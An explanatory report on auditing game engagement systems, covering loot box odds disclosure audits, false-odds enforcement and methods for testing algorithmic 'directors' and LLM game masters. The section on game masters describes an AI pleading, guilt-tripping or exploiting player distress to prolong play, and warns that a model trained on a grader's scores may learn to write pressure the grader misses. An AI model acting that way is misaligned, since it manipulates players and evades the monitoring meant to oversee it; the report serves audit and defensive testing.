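The legal researcher Leon Xiao and his colleagues have developed a simple, repeatable audit. They take the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country, play each for up to an hour, and check whether the games that sell loot boxes disclose the odds. *Gaming the system* did this in China. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) examined South Korea just after a disclosure law took effect and compared it with other countries. *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) examined Taiwan.

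| Place and year | Basis of the rule | Games with loot boxes that disclosed odds |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2020 | Specific law | 95.6% |
| UK, 2021 | Industry self-regulation | 64.0% |
| South Korea, 2024 | Specific law | 84.4% |
| Netherlands, 2024 | General consumer law | 34.9% |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Specific law | 89.2% for at least one box, 36.6% for all |

In their South Korean audit, Xiao and Park found that the button for viewing the odds in one EA football game led to an error page. They also found 31 games whose pages in Google's store didn't mention their loot boxes. The regulator confirmed all but one, which it couldn't examine, and promised to seek labels for them. In Taiwan, games must also warn players that a purchase doesn't guarantee a particular item. Huang and colleagues found no warning in 71 games, including 21 whose terms and conditions copied the rule requiring one.

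The Taiwanese figures also show what a quick audit misses. The Korean study checked only the first loot box found in each game, and by that standard Taiwan looks better than South Korea. Checking every loot box found in an hour cut Taiwan's figure by more than half. Even an hour isn't always enough, since Xiao and Park couldn't find loot boxes in three Korean games that were labelled in the store as having them.

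These studies also could not test whether the disclosed odds were true. In October 2026, 김's *'랜덤다이스·운빨존많겜' 111퍼센트, 확률형 아이템 균등 확률 거짓 고지로 '경고'* (2026) reported that South Korea's Fair Trade Commission had warned a studio for falsely telling players that every item within a tier was equally likely. In an earlier and far larger case, the commission found that Nexon had made popular results rarer in 2010, then removed some of them entirely from 2011 to 2021, while a notice said that nothing had changed, according to KED Global's *Nexon fined over MapleStory in-game item selling* (2024). It fined the company 11.6 billion won, about $8.9 million. Xiao and Park note that internal documents revealed the deception.

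An outsider can test a game's advertised odds by opening enough boxes. If the advertised chance of a sword is 1 percent, 300 boxes without one would be suspicious, because only 5 percent of buyers would be that unlucky if the claim were true. Detecting that a studio has halved the odds to 0.5 percent takes about 2,600 boxes, which cost $5,200 at $2 each. If 260 players each reported their next ten results, nobody would have to buy extra boxes, but the players would have to sign up beforehand so that people with unusual luck didn't dominate the sample.

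A company could answer the question much more cheaply from its own records. Xiao and Park want the law to make companies hand over past loot box results for auditing, share spending data and send researchers' questionnaires to players. They note that an EU law already makes large social media platforms share data on the advertising they show. In April 2027, new South Korean rules on foreign companies' local representatives will add a power to demand documents, 문 (2026) reports in *게임위, 해외 게임사업자 대상 세미나*.

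### Reading the code and replaying decisions

An auditor with access to the studio's systems can start by reading the reward code, mainly to see what it counts, how much weight each item gets, what time horizon it uses and which player data it draws on. If a trained model produces the score, the auditor also needs the model's training data, because the score's name may not match what it predicts.

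The experiment log should include the changes the team rejected, so that the auditor can count how often the team favored engagement or wellbeing when the two conflicted. The log is much more informative if the team had to write down its deciding measure before each test, because otherwise the team can pick whichever measure happened to improve.

In a test version of the game, auditors can set an account's history directly instead of playing for weeks to build it. They could create a player who has failed the same level twelve times by midnight, copy the account, and add past purchases to one copy. Luo and colleagues describe GameGen-Verifier, which sets up situations this way to check the rules of 100 generated web games. Its verdicts matched experts' 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 58.8 percent for an alternative method. Luo and colleagues caution that normal play may not be able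 to produce an invented situation, so auditors should start from real players' histories.

If the studio logs each decision, the auditor can also compute what the director would have done under a different objective. Suppose a studio claims its director optimizes rounds played, and the auditor replays 10,000 decisions. In 9,000 of them, optimizing rounds and optimizing income lead to the same choice, and the director made that choice every time. In the other 1,000, it chose the option that earns more 870 times. The director's choices therefore match the studio's claim 91.3 percent of the time overall, but only 13 percent of the time when the two objectives conflict.

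Replaying can also estimate how players would have fared, if the director made some of its choices at random and logged the chances. The auditor weights each player's outcome by how much more or less likely the new policy would be to make the same choice:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ (chance under the new policy / chance under the old one) × outcome.

Say the director suggested stopping to a random 100 of 1,000 players at midnight and gave the other 900 an easier level. The next morning, 70 of the 100 and 450 of the 900 were glad of how they had spent the evening, or 52 percent overall. Under a policy that suggested stopping half the time, the estimate would be

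(70 × 0.5/0.1 + 450 × 0.5/0.9) / 1,000 = 60 percent.

This method doesn't work for a choice the director never made. If the director never suggested stopping, the log has no information about how players would have responded. The method also covers only one decision at a time, although a different choice tonight would change the situations the director faces tomorrow.

Simulation can fill such gaps if it accurately predicts how players respond. Chen and colleagues ran four matchmaking rules on the same simulated population, 10,000 times for each pool size, and counted how many players kept playing. To check the simulation, they included one rule that did the opposite of their method. An auditor could add rules that optimize spending or wellbeing.

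### A group that never gets the director

To measure how a director affects players, a studio needs a holdout group of randomly chosen players who play without it. An ordinary experiment compares a new version with the previous one, whereas a permanent holdout group keeps the fixed rules through every update and receives the same proportion of new players each time. The puzzle-game trial is a good model for assigning players, but a holdout group should last longer, and the studio should survey both groups about their wellbeing, including people who have quit.

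A permanent group can catch harm that builds up too slowly for any single experiment to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the 5 percent level, a survey needs

*n* = 2 × 7.85 / *d*²

respondents in each group. (Rounding 2 × 7.85 up gives the 16 in the rule of thumb used for mood ratings.) Suppose a studio ships 50 changes, each of which lowers players' wellbeing by 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting one of them would take 628,000 respondents per group, so all 50 would probably pass. Together they lower wellbeing by 0.25 standard deviations, which a comparison with the holdout group could detect with about 250.

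A sensible target is to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations, one fifth of the 0.5 that Johannes and colleagues used as the threshold for a change people can feel. Detecting a change that small requires 15.7 / 0.1² = 1,570 respondents per group.

| What the studio wants to detect | Respondents per group | Players to invite per group if 1% respond |
|---|---|---|
| A change of 0.1 in the average player | 1,570 | 157,000 |
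| A change of 0.1 among the 5% of players most at risk | 31,400 | 3,140,000 |

If at-risk players are half as likely to respond as others, the last figure rises to 6.28 million. The overall average would move by 0.005, and detecting that change would take 628,000 respondents per group.

Studios can reduce these numbers. A short questionnaire at installation can identify players at risk, so the studio can send later surveys mainly to them. If starting and final wellbeing have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for starting wellbeing reduces 1,570 to about 1,000 (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). A studio that wants a small holdout can survey more players outside it. With nine times as many respondents outside the holdout as inside, it needs about 870 inside instead of 1,570.

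Larger samples leave two problems unsolved. In multiplayer games, players in the holdout group still meet opponents whose matches the director arranged, so the studio may have to assign whole regions instead of individuals, which makes chance differences between the groups larger. And if the director helps people, keeping it from the holdout group becomes harder to justify. Moving each person out of the group after a year would spread the disadvantage across more players.

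### Testing what a game master writes

An LLM game master's behaviour appears in its conversations, so an auditor can script difficult moments and read the replies.

| Situation | What the test player does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to quit | Says goodbye at different points in the story | A character pleads, blames the player or invents an emergency |
| Distress | Mentions real despair or debts | The reply treats it as part of the plot or uses it to prolong play |
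| Spending less | Asks for no more offers | An offer appears later, or a character hints at one |
| A long session | Plays for six hours | The story raises the stakes whenever play slows and never reaches a stopping point |

Each test needs a comparison. An auditor who tests how the director responds to a player in despair should also test a tragic scene in which only the player's character despairs, where the director should continue the scene rather than give a helpline number. The auditor should also repeat the tests with long histories, because the goodbyes in the companion-app audit by De Freitas and colleagues came after only four messages, and a game master may know a player for months. Even 300 goodbyes without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, by the same arithmetic as 300 loot boxes without a sword. In a game with a million goodbyes a day, a 1 percent rate would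 mean 10,000 failures daily.

People can't read that many conversations, so a second language model has to grade most of them, and people have to check the grader. Simple agreement is a poor check. If 5 percent of replies put pressure on the player, a grader that approves everything will agree with people 95 percent of the time. The auditor should instead have people label a random sample and measure how often the grader catches a bad reply and how often it flags a good one. If it catches 80 percent of bad replies, wrongly flags 3 percent of good ones and flags 7 percent overall, the true rate of bad replies is about

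(0.07 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 5.2 percent.

The studio shouldn't train its game master on the grader's scores, or the game master may learn to write pressure that the grader misses.

NCP-Bench, a published test by Luo and colleagues, has a similar design. It puts narrators into 100 settings based on films, has simulated players try to disrupt the plot, and uses language models to check each reply against a list of facts and plot commitments. The best narrator got through 20 turns without contradicting the list in only 42 percent of settings. Because the test only checks consistency, it would miss a narrator that tracks every fact correctly and uses those facts to keep a lonely player up late.

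### A record a studio could publish

The monitoring and reporting obligations in the UK government's December 2026 plan could include a standard public record, but the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport didn't specify in its announcement what companies must report. Here is an example record for an invented puzzle game.

| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Version and period | Director 4.2, January to June, 3.2 million players |
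| 2. Objective in the code | Expected rounds over the next 90 days; purchases have no weight |
| 3. What it can change | Boards and hints, but not prices, odds or notifications |
| 4. What it uses about players | Levels, attempts and time of day, but not age or spending |
| 5. Experiments | 40 run and 23 kept; the team chose income in 15 of 18 conflicts with enjoyment |
| 6. Staff targets | Half of the product manager's bonus depends on monthly income |
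| 7. Test accounts | Win rate 2 points lower for accounts with purchases (95 percent interval −5 to +1; 2,000 rounds of each kind) |
| 8. Holdout survey | Wellbeing 0.02 standard deviations lower with the director (−0.09 to +0.05; 1,600 of 160,000 invited players answered in each group) |
| 9. Players at risk | Wellbeing 0.15 standard deviations lower (−0.46 to +0.16; 80 respondents in each group) |
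| 10. Auditor | An outside firm, paid by the studio, that read the code and logs but not staff messages |

A studio that published only items 2 to 4 would make a good impression. Items 5 and 6 suggest that the people who run this director give income more weight than its code does. Item 8 is fairly reassuring about the average player, but the survey reached too few at-risk players to rule out serious harm to them. A reader could reasonably ask the studio to survey more at-risk players before the next version.

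### Secrecy, cheating and cost

Such a record includes the director's aim and results but leaves out the formulas and thresholds a competitor would need, so it doesn't give away the trade secrets studios will worry about. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read the formulas and thresholds. EA revealed more than this when it published the recursion behind its puzzle director.

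Some secrecy also protects the game, because players who know the exact rules can exploit them. In the puzzle-game trial, anyone who knew the threshold could have kept the boards easy by playing 19 rounds a week. Players can learn that a director is designed to keep them playing without learning the threshold.

A studio might also cheat the audit by recognizing test accounts from their new devices or mechanical play and treating them gently. Auditors can look for this by comparing test accounts with recordings donated by ordinary players who have similar histories. The studio can also send the auditor a hash of its logs each month, a short code that will no longer match the logs if anyone edits them later. A hash can't reveal an experiment that nobody logged, so the auditor should also check the logs against the versions of the game that players received.

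The cost depends mostly on the survey. Ballou and colleagues paid participants £2 for a ten-minute questionnaire and £0.20 for a one-minute screening. At those rates, surveying two groups of 1,570 people would cost £6,280. To find that many in a subgroup that makes up 5 percent of players, a studio would have to screen 62,800 people, which would cost another £12,560. Staff time and the auditor's fee are extra. If the director earns 8 cents per player a month, as it did in the puzzle-game trial, withholding it from 160,000 players costs another $12,800 a month.

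A large publisher can afford this, but a three-person studio can't, and it may not have enough players for the survey anyway. South Korea exempts companies with average annual revenue below 100 million won, about $72,000, from its loot box disclosure rules. A higher threshold could exempt small studios from the holdout survey while still requiring the first six items, which take little effort to write down because the studio already knows the answers.
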